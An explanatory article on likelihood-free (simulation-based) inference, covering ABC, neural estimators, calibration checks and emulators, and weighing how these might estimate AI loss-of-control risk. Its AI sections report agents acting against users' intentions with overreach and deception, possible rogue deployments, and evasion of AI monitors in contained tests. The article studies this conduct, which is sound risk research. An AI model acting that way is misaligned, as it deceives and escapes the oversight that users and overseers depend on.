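# Likelihood-free inference for AI threat models that cannot be simulated

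## What is likelihood-free inference, and what would it need in order to assess an AI threat?

Likelihood-free inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating the unknown numbers in a model by running it many times and comparing its output with real observations. Scientists use these methods when they can write a program that imitates a process but cannot calculate how probable any particular set of data would be. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2020) describes how physicists used one such method in the discovery of the Higgs boson. Epidemiologists, cosmologists and neuroscientists use others.

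Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI systems, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for better ways of assessing that risk. Nobody has a formula for the probability, but likelihood-free methods might be able to estimate it through simulation. Whether this could work depends on what the methods need as input, which is easiest to explain with the example of a disease outbreak.

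### An outbreak with missing cases

Suppose one person in a household of three brings home a new infection. A health office wants to know how contagious it is, but its only data from the household is that exactly one person tested positive. Each infected person had a 50% chance of taking a test, so one, two or all three people could have been infected.

A statistician would start with a simulator, a program that takes values for the model's unknown numbers, called parameters, and produces artificial data, usually with some randomness. The only parameter here is q, the chance that an infected person infects a given housemate before recovering. The program draws random numbers to decide who infects whom and who takes a test, then prints the number of positive tests.

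The statistician also needs some probabilities. The prior is the probability she gives to each value of q before looking at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data (one positive test) if q has a particular value. The posterior is the probability she gives to each value of q after taking the data into account. Bayes' rule connects them. With θ for the parameters and x for the data, it reads:

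p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x)

The posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by p(x), the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Dividing by p(x) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that q is either 0.3 or 0.8 and that the two are equally probable beforehand. Working out the likelihood for q = 0.3 means listing everything that could have happened out of sight:

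| What happened in the household | Probability if q = 0.3 | Probability of exactly one positive test | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else caught it | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.245 |
| One housemate caught it and passed it no further | 0.294 | 0.500 | 0.147 |
| One housemate caught it, then infected the other | 0.126 | 0.375 | 0.047 |
| Both housemates caught it from the first person | 0.090 | 0.375 | 0.034 |

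The products add up to 0.473, which is the likelihood. The same sum for q = 0.8 is 0.388. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of the milder value at 0.473 / (0.473 + 0.388), or 55%, barely above the 50% we started with. If the office had tested everybody and found a single infection, the probability would have been 92%. Leaving people untested loses a great deal of information. It also creates most of the work, because with full testing we would have needed only the first row of the table.

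Data from a town are bulkier than a single count, so statisticians often reduce them to summary statistics, numbers computed from the data and used in their place, such as the total number of cases or the date of the peak. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in their practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference*, define a good summary as one that retains as much information about the parameters as possible. A summary can easily lose information that matters. For example, Mao and Deardon (2026), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models*, point out that a daily case curve leaves out where the infected individuals were, and their locations carry information about how quickly transmission falls off with distance.

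### Too many hidden histories

The household needed a table of four rows. Now take a closed population of 100 people over ten time steps. Each person either escapes infection or catches it at one of the ten steps, which allows 11^100 combinations, a number with 105 digits. Many of those combinations are impossible (somebody has to be infectious before anybody else can catch the disease), but far too many remain to list. In general form, with z for a hidden history, the likelihood is

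p(x | θ) = Σ p(x, z | θ), summed over every possible z.

When the hidden quantities vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, which Cranmer and colleagues describe as covering every path the simulator could take from its inputs to its output. Statisticians call such a likelihood intractable because, although the program defines it completely, nobody can compute it in a reasonable time.

In the standard epidemic model, people move from susceptible to infected to removed. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, show that if an observer records every infection and recovery, the likelihood is a formula that one can write down. If only the recoveries are recorded, the likelihood requires an integral over all the courses the infections could have taken. Stockdale, Kypraios and O’Neill (2019), in *Pair-based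 likelihood approximations for stochastic epidemic models*, explain that this integral has no neat shortcut because the unknown infection times constrain one another. Each person must be infected before recovering, and recoveries can never outnumber infections. Under-reporting makes the calculation harder still. In the version that Mao and Deardon study, a person with no report is either uninfected or infected but unreported, and the calculation has to allow for both.

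Simulating the epidemic still takes little computation. A program set to q = 0.3 and run 10,000 times on the household above would print "one positive test" in roughly 4,730 runs, without anyone having to draw up the table. All the methods in the family exploit the fact that it is easier to generate data from a likelihood than to compute the likelihood itself.

Likelihood-based methods can sometimes still be used when the likelihood is intractable. One older technique treats each unseen infection as an unknown and explores possible infection histories along with the parameters. Stockdale and colleagues note that it works poorly in large populations, but Mao and Deardon found in a simulation study that it was the most accurate option whenever it converged. Simulation-based methods are useful for their speed and generality, but where a likelihood calculation is feasible, it remains the standard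 they have to beat.

### Why "likelihood-free" is a misnomer

Cranmer and colleagues call the name "likelihood-free inference" "a bit of a misnomer", because the methods typically try to estimate the likelihood that nobody can compute. They prefer "simulation-based inference", and most recent authors follow them. The older name could also mislead readers from AI risk, where models are lacking as much as formulas, because it suggests a way of getting probabilities without a model of how the data arise. None of these methods can do that. The same review calls running the simulator "an integral part of all inference methods". Deistler and colleagues accept any program that runs forward from parameters to data, even one whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Even that requirement is hard to meet for a process that nobody knows how to write down.

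Learning theory may offer a way around the requirement. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner with access to a simulator can make predictions about strongly interdependent data with error guarantees like those for independent data. The guarantee weakens as the simulator's distribution departs from the true one. The paper also constructs a universal simulator that covers every process a computer could generate efficiently, so the learner need not know the mechanism in advance. A similar approach is unlikely to replace a missing model of AI catastrophe, because the learner in these proofs makes a long series of predictions and receives the right answer after each one, and nobody will have a long series of AI catastrophes to learn from.

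### A threat in three steps

In AI safety, a threat model is a stated chain of steps by which an AI system could lead to serious harm. In a simple one, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) acts against its instructions, nobody notices in time, and large-scale harm follows.

The beginning of this chain has already been observed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases so far in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 have elements of both overreach and deception. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents at work inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that they plausibly had the ability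 and the motive to start a minimal one.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by Scientific American, the chain began but then stopped. An agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against a real software maintainer in a sustained and potentially deceptive way, without specific instructions to do so. General monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, the maintainer rejected the agent's code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs.

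The probability that an agent causes large-scale harm undetected in a given stretch of work is a × m × h, where a is the probability that it acts against its instructions, m is the probability that people miss it if it does, and h is the probability that large-scale harm follows if they miss it. Even this simple formula has the same problem as the household example. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions and its staff find ten incidents. Perhaps agents misbehave once in 50,000 sessions and staff catch half the cases, which leaves ten undetected. Or perhaps agents misbehave once in 10,000 sessions and staff catch a tenth, which leaves ninety. The count of ten fits both equally well. Epidemiologists can settle the matter by testing the blood of people who never reported symptoms, and a company could similarly audit a random sample of its agents' logs, provided that the auditors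 recognise misbehaviour when they see it.

Nothing comparable exists for h, since no such large-scale harm has occurred. If nothing in a simulator connects h to something people can observe, the data cannot change the estimate of h, and its posterior is identical to its prior. A program that only tossed three weighted coins, with probabilities a, m and h, would have this problem however many times one ran it. A useful simulator would have to generate the kinds of record that people collect, such as incident reports and monitoring alerts, and generate harm from the same underlying causes, so that evidence about the records is also evidence about the harm. In an epidemic model, the infection rate provides this connection because it governs both the cases already reported and the deaths still to come. For the AI chain, somebody would have to find a quantity that affects both the records and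 the harm, and specify how it does so.

### Three senses of "cannot simulate"

People who say that nobody can simulate an AI catastrophe may be referring to any of three obstacles, and likelihood-free methods handle some of these much better than others.

One obstacle is computing time. The program exists, but each run takes so long that researchers can complete only a few hundred. Deistler and colleagues warn that too few simulations can lead to poor inference. This is the obstacle that simulation-based methods address directly. Researchers can reuse a stored set of runs for many analyses, choose each new run where it will be most informative, or train a fast statistical approximation (a surrogate) to replace the slow program.

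Another is ignorance of the mechanism. Researchers know roughly what kind of process they face but could write several different programs for it. Chatha and colleagues say this is normal in infectious disease modelling, where rival models often look equally plausible at first. The methods help to a degree, because researchers can simulate from every rival and check which ones tend to produce data like the real data, but the help is modest when data are scarce. In a trial with 100 simulated people, ten time steps and a known true model, their test used a 5% threshold and rejected a wrong model, in which nobody ever recovers, only about 42% of the time. It almost never told the true model apart from one in which recovered people slowly become susceptible again. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions poses a similar problem, since it may have misread an ambiguous request or may be pursuing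 some aim that it picked up in training. These two mechanisms could produce similar incident reports this year but very different behaviour in a more capable system. The comparison is also limited to the programs that researchers have thought to write.

The last obstacle is that the system, or the setting in which it would do harm, does not exist yet. Likelihood-free methods cannot help by themselves here, because there is no program to run and no observation to compare it with, so researchers build substitutes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, assume that nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. They scored 13 models on component tests of misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, multiplied the three scores, and compared the product with each model's failure rate in 400 contained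 test cases. The correlation across models was 0.84. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the risky objective and got past an AI monitor, so the experiment covers the first two steps of the chain but not the third. The result is good evidence that simple tests can predict which models will fail in elaborate ones, but it does not give the probability that any model will cause a disaster outside the laboratory.

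More experiments of this sort may not be enough. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which they define as a grade for the evidence and explicitly not a probability. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. The reviewers add that responsible research may never meet that standard for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape control would have to give it a real chance to escape.

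### Whether anyone has tried

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply approximate Bayesian computation, neural posterior estimation or any other simulation-based inference method to a catastrophic AI scenario, though several are similar enough to be mistaken for doing so.

Some analyses run simulations, but only forwards, from inputs to outcomes. In a Monte Carlo risk analysis, the analyst assumes a range for each input, draws thousands of combinations and counts how often disaster results. Inference goes the other way, from observed data back to the inputs. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) uses Monte Carlo runs to evaluate AI decisions, and its results are conditional on the program that generates the scenarios. Where that program is not well calibrated, the paper treats the results as bounds under stated assumptions, not as estimates of real-world frequencies.

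*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the rate of rare misbehaviour from data. The method samples answers from a version of the model that researchers have steered towards bad behaviour, then reweights them to recover the original model's rate. This efficiently measures something like the first step of the chain. It works because the model already exists and anyone with access can sample from it.

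Other work estimates the probabilities by judgement. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one team continually write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance and risk specialists estimate the probability and cost of each, with each group's work informing the other's. No step compares simulated data with observed data. This division of labour is currently typical of the field. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls comprehensive AI risk modelling "still in its infancy" and notes that scenario building and quantification often develop separately. A simulator would have to combine them, because its code describes the scenario and its parameters are the quantities to estimate.

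## How do these methods turn simulations into probabilities?

If a simulator produces the kinds of records people keep, the simplest way to get a posterior from it is to try many parameter values and keep the ones whose simulated data come close to the real data. Statisticians call this approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). Newer methods, most of which train neural networks on the simulations, often need fewer runs. They estimate the same posterior, but ABC makes it easiest to see where it comes from.

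### Guess, simulate, compare

The idea dates from 1984, when the statistician Donald Rubin described it as a thought experiment (Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues, *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, 2013). Population geneticists turned it into a working method in the 1990s to estimate how long ago a group of people last shared an ancestor. DNA samples do not record the family tree connecting the people they came from, so the likelihood has to cover every possible tree, much as the household table had to cover every possible chain of infection. *Inferring coalescence times from DNA sequence data* (Tavaré, Balding and colleagues, 1997) simulated trees instead, and kept a run if its DNA sequences differed from one another at about as many positions as the real ones did.

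Pritchard, Seielstad and colleagues (1999), in *Population Growth of Human Y Chromosomes*, adapted the method to eight stretches of repetitive DNA from 445 men. Their simulator had five unknowns: the mutation rate, the variability of mutation sizes, the size of the ancestral population, the rate at which it grew and the date when growth began. The procedure was a loop:

1. Draw a value for each unknown from its prior.
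2. Run the simulator with those values to produce an artificial sample of chromosomes.
3. Compute three summary statistics from the artificial sample: the average variance in the number of repeats, the average chance that two men differ at a given stretch, and the number of distinct chromosome types.
4. If all three are within a set percentage of the real figures, keep the parameter values. Otherwise throw them away.
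5. Return to step 1.

Pritchard and colleagues repeated the loop at least a million times for each analysis and generally kept about one run in a thousand. The values from the kept runs are a sample from the posterior, so we can find a probability by counting. If growth began more than 20,000 years ago in 300 of 1,000 kept runs, the posterior probability that it began that early is 30%.

Counting works because a parameter value is kept only if it is drawn and its simulated data match the real data. The prior determines how often the value is drawn, and the likelihood determines approximately how often its data match. Multiplying the two gives Bayes' rule without anyone having to write down the likelihood. In this case, the data lowered the average estimate of the time since the men's last common ancestor from 1.24 million years under the prior to 46,000 years under the posterior, which had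 a 95% interval from 16,000 to 126,000 years.

The percentage in step 4 is the tolerance. Pritchard and colleagues used 10% or less and found that tightening it further typically made little difference to their intervals. In general, a small tolerance is accurate but wastes simulations. With continuous data, no simulation matches exactly, so a tolerance of zero would reject every run. A very large tolerance is useless because, as Sunnåker and colleagues point out, if every run passes, the accepted runs reproduce the prior.

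### Sixteen incident reports

The same loop can be applied to undetected AI incidents. Suppose the true number of incidents at a company averages 10, 40 or 160 a year, and staff report each one with probability 0.1 or 0.4. That makes six combinations, all equally probable beforehand. The number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Its mean is the incident rate times the reporting probability. This year the company received 16 reports.

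An analyst simulates 1,000 years for each combination and keeps the years with 14 to 18 reports, a tolerance of 2. For comparison, the last column shows the results for a tolerance of 12.

| True incidents a year | Chance of a report | Average reports a year | Survivors, tolerance 2 | Survivors, tolerance 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 567 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 567 |
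| 40 | 0.4 | 16 | 468 | 998 |
| 160 | 0.1 | 16 | 468 | 998 |
| 160 | 0.4 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

These are expected numbers, and a real run would vary around them. With the tolerance at 2, nearly all the survivors come from two combinations, in equal numbers. The looser tolerance gives 36% of the posterior to combinations that average only 4 reports a year, although the exact calculation gives them less than 0.01%.

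However, a tolerance need not count as an error. *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (2008) shows that rejection ABC gives the exact posterior for a slightly different problem, in which the data contain an additional error spread evenly across the tolerance. A tolerance of 2 is therefore the right choice here if the company's tally could be off by up to two reports in either direction, with every size of error equally likely.

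The 16 reports let the analyst rule out four of the six combinations. The remaining two each have a probability of one half, but they differ by a factor of four in the number of incidents. Collecting reports for longer would not help her choose between them, because the likelihood depends only on the product of the two unknowns. Over ten years, both combinations predict 160 reports, with the same scatter. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would settle its value. With reports of this kind, the product is identifiable, but neither of its factors is.

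An audit could settle the matter quickly. Suppose the audit is equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents, and it finds 20, of which staff had reported 7. The probability of that result is 16.6% if staff report four in ten incidents and 0.2% if they report one in ten. The odds become about 84 to 1 in favour of 40 incidents a year.

Pritchard and colleagues faced much the same problem. Two of their three summaries can each be used to estimate the product of population size and mutation rate. They could learn about population size because they built mutation rate estimates from earlier studies into the prior. Their own data barely changed the average mutation rate, from 0.0008 per generation to 0.0007, but lowered the estimated size of the ancestral population from 36,000 to 1,000. The population estimate therefore depends on both the chromosome data and the earlier mutation studies.

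### Why more summaries make it worse

A yearly total discards most of what the company knows, such as when the incidents happened and which systems were involved. Comparing more summaries would use more of this information, but it would also make a simulation more likely to miss at least one of them by chance. If the company compared ten independent counts, each averaging 16, instead of one, even a run with exactly the right parameter values would match all ten to within 2 only about once in 2,000 attempts. With twenty counts, this would happen about once in 4 million attempts.

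The analyst can then either run far more simulations or loosen the tolerance and accept poor matches. Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, describes the result as a balance between keeping the number of summaries low and keeping them informative. *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2013) puts a figure on the cost. With q summaries and n simulations, the error of a well-tuned ABC estimate shrinks in proportion to

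n^(−2/(q + 4)),

whereas the error of an ordinary simulated average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many runs. For ABC it takes about 6 times as many with one summary, 11 times with three, 128 times with ten and 4,096 times with twenty. The formula holds only in the limit of many simulations and a small tolerance, so, as Prangle notes, it may not describe looser analyses exactly.

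Ideally, a handful of summaries would keep all the information in the data about the parameters. Statisticians call such summaries sufficient. Prangle explains why so small a sufficient set is rarely available. By a classical theorem for independent observations, under some technical conditions, only one family of models has sufficient summaries as few in number as its parameters. Models in that family generally have computable likelihoods, so ABC is unnecessary for them. For other models, researchers select summaries from a list of candidates, combine candidates by regression or borrow summaries from a simpler model. All these approaches depend on the researcher's judgement about which candidates or simpler model to use.

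Matching a summary exactly also does not give the right answer if the summary leaves out relevant information. Sunnåker and colleagues simulated a system that flips between two states and summarised each run by the number of flips. Even with a tolerance of zero, the ABC posterior differed considerably from the exact one.

### Replacing matches with a bell curve

Synthetic likelihood uses the simulations differently. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credit the method to the statistician Simon Wood, who proposed it in 2010. The analyst picks one set of parameter values, runs the simulator many times and records the average μ and the covariance Σ of the summaries (how much each varies and how they vary together). She then assumes that the summaries follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and reads off its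 height at the real data:

p(S(x) | θ) ≈ Normal(S(x); μ(θ), Σ(θ))

Here S(x) are the summaries of the real data. The bell curve's height at S(x) serves as the likelihood in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a procedure that steps from one set of parameter values to another and spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. Every step needs a fresh batch of simulations. If the summaries may all be correlated, the number of runs in each batch grows with the square of the number of summaries. The number of runs ABC needs grows faster, so synthetic likelihood can handle more summaries. It suits summaries that are sums or averages over many roughly independent parts, because these tend towards a bell curve.

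In the incident example, the bell curve approximation gives 16 reports a likelihood of 0.0997 for combinations that average 16 reports, close to the exact value of 0.0992. For combinations that average 4, it gives about 3 in a billion, when the exact value is 3.8 in a million. This error of more than a thousandfold doesn't matter here, because both values are negligible beside 0.099. It would matter a great deal to someone studying the rare outcomes themselves, because a bell curve is least reliable in its tails.

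### Training a network on the simulations

Rejection ABC throws away nearly all its runs. Neural posterior estimation learns from every one of them. Researchers draw parameter values θ from the prior, simulate data x for each and train a neural network to work backwards. Given x, the network outputs a probability distribution q(θ | x). Training adjusts the network to make the average of

−log q(θ | x)

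over the simulated pairs as small as possible. The penalty is large whenever the network gave a low probability to the parameter values that had in fact produced the data.

The average penalty is lowest when q is the exact posterior, as the incident reports illustrate. Among the simulated years with 16 reports, half had an underlying rate of 40 incidents and half had a rate of 160. A network that gives each rate a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 every time. If it gave 90% to the lower rate, the penalty would be 0.11 in half the cases and 2.30 in the others, an average of 1.20. Training therefore pushes the network towards the even split, which is the exact posterior in this example.

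Once trained, the network can produce a posterior for 16 reports, or 12 or 30, in milliseconds. Researchers call this amortised inference because they run the simulations and train the network once, then reuse it for all later inferences. Cranmer and colleagues note that ABC has to repeat most of its work for every new data set.

For continuous parameters, the output is usually a normalising flow, a type of network that reshapes a simple bell curve through a series of reversible steps. Researchers can also train it together with a second network that first compresses the raw data, so they don't have to choose summaries by hand. Deistler and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated signals from merging black holes. Each observation has two series of 8,192 measurements, far too many for ABC to compare directly. After 75,000 simulations, the network could infer the masses of the two black holes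 and passed the calibration checks that the guide recommends.

Neural likelihood estimation trains a network to estimate the probability of the data given the parameters by minimising the average of −log q(x | θ). To get a posterior, the user multiplies the learned likelihood by the prior and runs MCMC. This takes longer for each data set than neural posterior estimation, but a network that has learned the likelihood of one year of incident reports can also be used on three or thirty years, because the likelihoods of independent years multiply. With neural posterior estimation, researchers would have to simulate and train on data sets of every length they expected to analyse.

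Neural ratio estimation trains a network to classify pairs of parameter values and data. In half of the pairs, the genuine ones, the parameter values produced the data. In the rest, the data came from a different random draw. Training penalises the network for misjudging which pairs are genuine, usually with a measure called binary cross-entropy. If the network gives a pair a probability d of being genuine, then d / (1 − d) estimates p(x | θ) / p(x), the factor by which the data multiply the prior. For 16 reports and the combination of 40 incidents with a reporting chance of 0.4, the ideal network would output d = 0.75, a ratio of 3, which raises the combination's probability from a prior of one sixth to one half.

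Deistler and colleagues compare the practical merits of the three:

| Method | Time for each new data set | Preferred when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural posterior estimation | Milliseconds | There are many data sets to analyse, the data are raw and bulky, or the simulator often crashes | Needs many more simulations for repeated observations |
| Neural likelihood estimation | Seconds to minutes | Observations are repeated and independent, and simulations are expensive | Copes poorly with raw, bulky data |
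| Neural ratio estimation | Seconds to minutes | Observations are repeated and computing power for training is scarce | Discarding crashed runs can bias the answer, as it can in likelihood estimation |

They suggest neural posterior estimation as the default. For important questions, they recommend running more than one method, since agreement between them is some evidence that the computation is right.

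There is no reliable rule for how many simulations a network needs. Deistler and colleagues collected 106 published examples and found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the number of simulations. They report that most successful applications have used at least a few thousand simulations. One study of the brain's hippocampus used only 500 for 18 parameters, while Deistler and colleagues used 3 million in their own neuroscience example.

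### Spending the runs where they matter

If the prior is broad, most simulations use parameter values that could never have produced the real data. Sequential methods avoid some of this waste by working in rounds. Researchers train a network on a first batch of runs, use its rough posterior for the real observation to choose the next parameter values, simulate again and retrain. All three neural methods have sequential versions, and *sbi reloaded* (Boelts, Deistler and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software package that includes both the sequential and amortised versions.

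Deistler and colleagues report that sequential methods can cut the number of simulations by a factor of ten or more. However, the resulting network is specialised for one observation, so anyone with new data has to start again. If the first round is too small, the search may also settle on the wrong region and never leave it. Later rounds don't draw from the prior, so early versions of sequential posterior estimation needed a corrected training objective, which was often numerically unstable. A newer version draws from a truncated version of the prior and keeps the ordinary objective.

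The method suits cases with a single important observation and a simulator that takes minutes or hours per run. For slower simulators, researchers use surrogates such as Gaussian processes, which predict the output of runs they have not performed.

### Checking the computation

For almost any realistic simulator, researchers don't know the exact posterior, so they cannot check a network's answer against it. Instead, they draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data from them, run the inference and see where these known values fall in the resulting posterior. Repeating this a few hundred times shows whether the stated uncertainty is about right on average.

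In simulation-based calibration, the researcher draws perhaps 1,000 values from each posterior and ranks the true value among them. If the posteriors are correct, every rank is equally common. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) explains how to read the histogram of ranks. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow, because the true value often falls near their edges, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

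Expected coverage is a closely related check. For each test case, the researcher finds the most probable region that holds, say, 90% of the posterior, then counts how often the true values lie inside it across all the cases. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) defines a method as overconfident if this happens less than 90% of the time and conservative if it happens more often. Rank checks usually take one parameter at a time, so they can show which parameter is causing a problem but can miss errors in how parameters vary together. Coverage of the joint region detects such errors but doesn't show which parameters are involved.

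*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* applied the coverage check to a simulated oscillator with three unknown parameters, using 200 test cases. For all three parameters, the true values fell inside the stated intervals slightly less often than they should have, which the paper interprets as mild overconfidence. With 200 cases, a measured coverage of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a check of this size detects large failures much better than small ones.

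A network that ignored the data and returned the prior every time would also pass the check, because its coverage would be perfect. In the incident example, it could give each combination a probability of one sixth whatever the number of reports and still pass. Laplante and colleagues propose alternative measures that do not generally give the prior a perfect score. The check can also miss errors that cancel out when averaged over different data sets. Some local checks examine the neighbourhood of one observation, but they need more simulations. In their neuroscience example, Deistler and colleagues used 300 simulations for the average checks and 20,000 for a local one.

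### Overconfident networks

These checks have repeatedly found overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) presents experiments in which neural approximations led to overconfident conclusions. Delaunoy first published the experiments in a 2022 paper with Joeri Hermans and others.

Training on too few simulations is a common cause of overconfident posteriors. Training minimises the average penalty over the training pairs, and a flexible network can reduce that average by placing a sharp peak on each set of parameter values in those pairs. On new data the peaks are in the wrong places. Laplante and colleagues give an example from a predator-prey model. A network trained on few simulations concentrated its posterior away from the true values, while one trained on many more gave a wider posterior that included them.

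Delaunoy argues that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence, because a posterior that is too narrow can lead scientists to reject the truth, while one that is too wide only leaves them unable to reject something false. This is persuasive for science, where a question can stay open. Excessive doubt also harms a company that has to decide whether to shut down a product, though the company would probably still rather know that the true figure might be 160 incidents than be wrongly sure of 40.

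Several remedies now exist. Delaunoy and colleagues introduced "balancing", an extra term in the training objective that favours cautious answers, for ratio estimation in 2022 and extended it to posterior estimation in 2023. Another group added a direct penalty for errors in coverage. Delaunoy's later work uses Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's settings as uncertain and widen the posterior accordingly. They can work with few training simulations, so they suit simulators that need a lot of computation. Other methods leave the network unchanged and adjust its intervals afterwards to guarantee their coverage. Laplante and colleagues object that this adjustment does not fix a poor posterior, and that the penalty methods offer no guarantees and may produce answers too vague to use.

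Their own proposal trains the network against a worst case. It minimises the highest average penalty over all distributions within a chosen distance of the simulated pairs, rather than the penalty on those pairs alone. This penalises a sharp peak on one training example, because a small shift in the example would miss the peak. At a distance of zero this is ordinary training, and larger distances give more cautious posteriors. Coverage and calibration improved consistently across their benchmark problems. The theoretical guarantee requires a distance large enough to include the simulator's true distribution, and the user has to choose that distance without knowing the distribution.

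These remedies and the calibration and coverage checks use only cases generated by the simulator, with parameters drawn from the analyst's own prior. The checks can establish that an algorithm has correctly computed what the simulator and prior imply, but not that the simulator resembles the process that produced the real data. When it does not, the methods can behave erratically.

Suppose the company has 800 incidents a year and its staff report one in fifty. It would receive about 16 reports. The six-combination analysis would still divide its probability between 40 and 160 incidents, and its calibration would be perfect. Deistler and colleagues also recommend a posterior predictive check, which does use the real observation. The analyst runs the simulator with parameter values from the posterior and sees whether the output looks like the data. This check would also miss the error, because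 both surviving combinations produce about 16 reports a year. A larger audit could reveal it. If auditors found 200 incidents and staff had reported only 4 of them, the analyst would know that something was wrong with her model, since even the lower of her two reporting rates predicts about 20 reports.

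## What can be done when the simulator is too slow to run often enough?

Some simulators are too slow for the methods described so far. Vernon, Owen and colleagues (2022) report in *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE* that JUNE, a Covid-19 model that follows about 55 million simulated residents of England, takes around ten hours per run on 64 processor cores. They began with 150 runs. At that speed, the million runs that Pritchard and colleagues used for a single analysis would take more than 1,100 years.

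Researchers can fit a surrogate, also called an emulator, to the few runs they have and use it instead of the simulator to predict what other runs would have produced. Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues (2022) report in *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* that emulators in their own applications were between a hundred and ten billion times faster than the simulators they replaced.

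### Predicting runs nobody has performed

The classic emulator is a Gaussian process. It treats the outputs at any group of settings (a setting is one choice of values for all the parameters) as draws from a joint normal distribution, in which nearby settings have strongly correlated outputs. A common formula for the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is

c = exp(−d² / ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades.

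Suppose an analyst has a slow outbreak simulator that gives the same output every time she runs it at the same setting. It predicts hospital admissions on the worst day. Before running it, she expects about 100 admissions, with a standard deviation of 40. She runs it once, with an infection probability q of 0.3, and gets 160. At any other setting, the emulator gives

prediction = 100 + c × (160 − 100)

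standard deviation = 40 × √(1 − c²)

With a length scale of 0.2, the results are:

| q | Correlation with the run at 0.3 | Predicted admissions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 160 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 156 | 14 |
| 0.40 | 0.78 | 147 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 122 | 37 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 101 | 40 |

The emulator's prediction nearly matches the run's result for inputs close to that run, and returns to what the analyst believed at the start for inputs far from it. A second run at q = 0.5 would cut the standard deviation at q = 0.4 from 25 to 13.

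For n runs with outputs y, the same calculation uses matrices:

prediction = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here m and σ are the initial mean and standard deviation, K holds the covariances between the runs, and k holds the covariances between each run and the new setting. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation needed for fitting grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs multiplies it by eight. This is a serious problem with many thousands of runs but a minor one with a few hundred, which is all that a slow simulator usually allows.

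The outputs y do not appear in the variance formula, so once the analyst has fixed σ and ℓ, the stated uncertainty depends only on where she ran the simulator. If admissions jump at some threshold between two runs, the emulator will draw a smooth curve through the gap and give the same uncertainty as if there were no jump. Researchers therefore hold back some runs and compare them with the emulator's predictions. Iskauskas and colleagues treat errors of more than three standard deviations as a warning, and errors that are all below one as a sign that the emulator's stated uncertainty may be too large. Most emulators in this field replace the constant m with a simple polynomial. Vernon and colleagues explain that a Gaussian process on its own can usually capture either the broad trend or the local detail, but rarely both.

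### The gap between the simulator and the world

An emulator estimates what the simulator would produce, which may differ from what happens in reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed what has become the standard way to connect the two:

observation = simulator at its best setting + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy is the error that remains even when every parameter has its best value, because the simulator simplifies the real process or leaves part of it out.

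A falling ball shows how discrepancy differs from measurement error. The chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* in Robert Gramacy's textbook on surrogates uses data from two researchers who timed the fall of a light plastic ball, dropping it three times from each of 21 heights. A simulator might include gravity and air resistance but ignore the ball's spin. Dropping the ball a hundred times from each height would average out the timing errors, but the error from ignoring spin would remain. That error could also vary with height, so Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the discrepancy as an unknown function and model it with a separate Gaussian process.

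The drawback of this flexibility, Collins and colleagues warn, is that the data alone cannot separate the parameters from the discrepancy, so the analyst has to constrain at least one of them in advance. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method as more dependable for predicting the real system than for estimating parameters.

### Ruling settings out in waves

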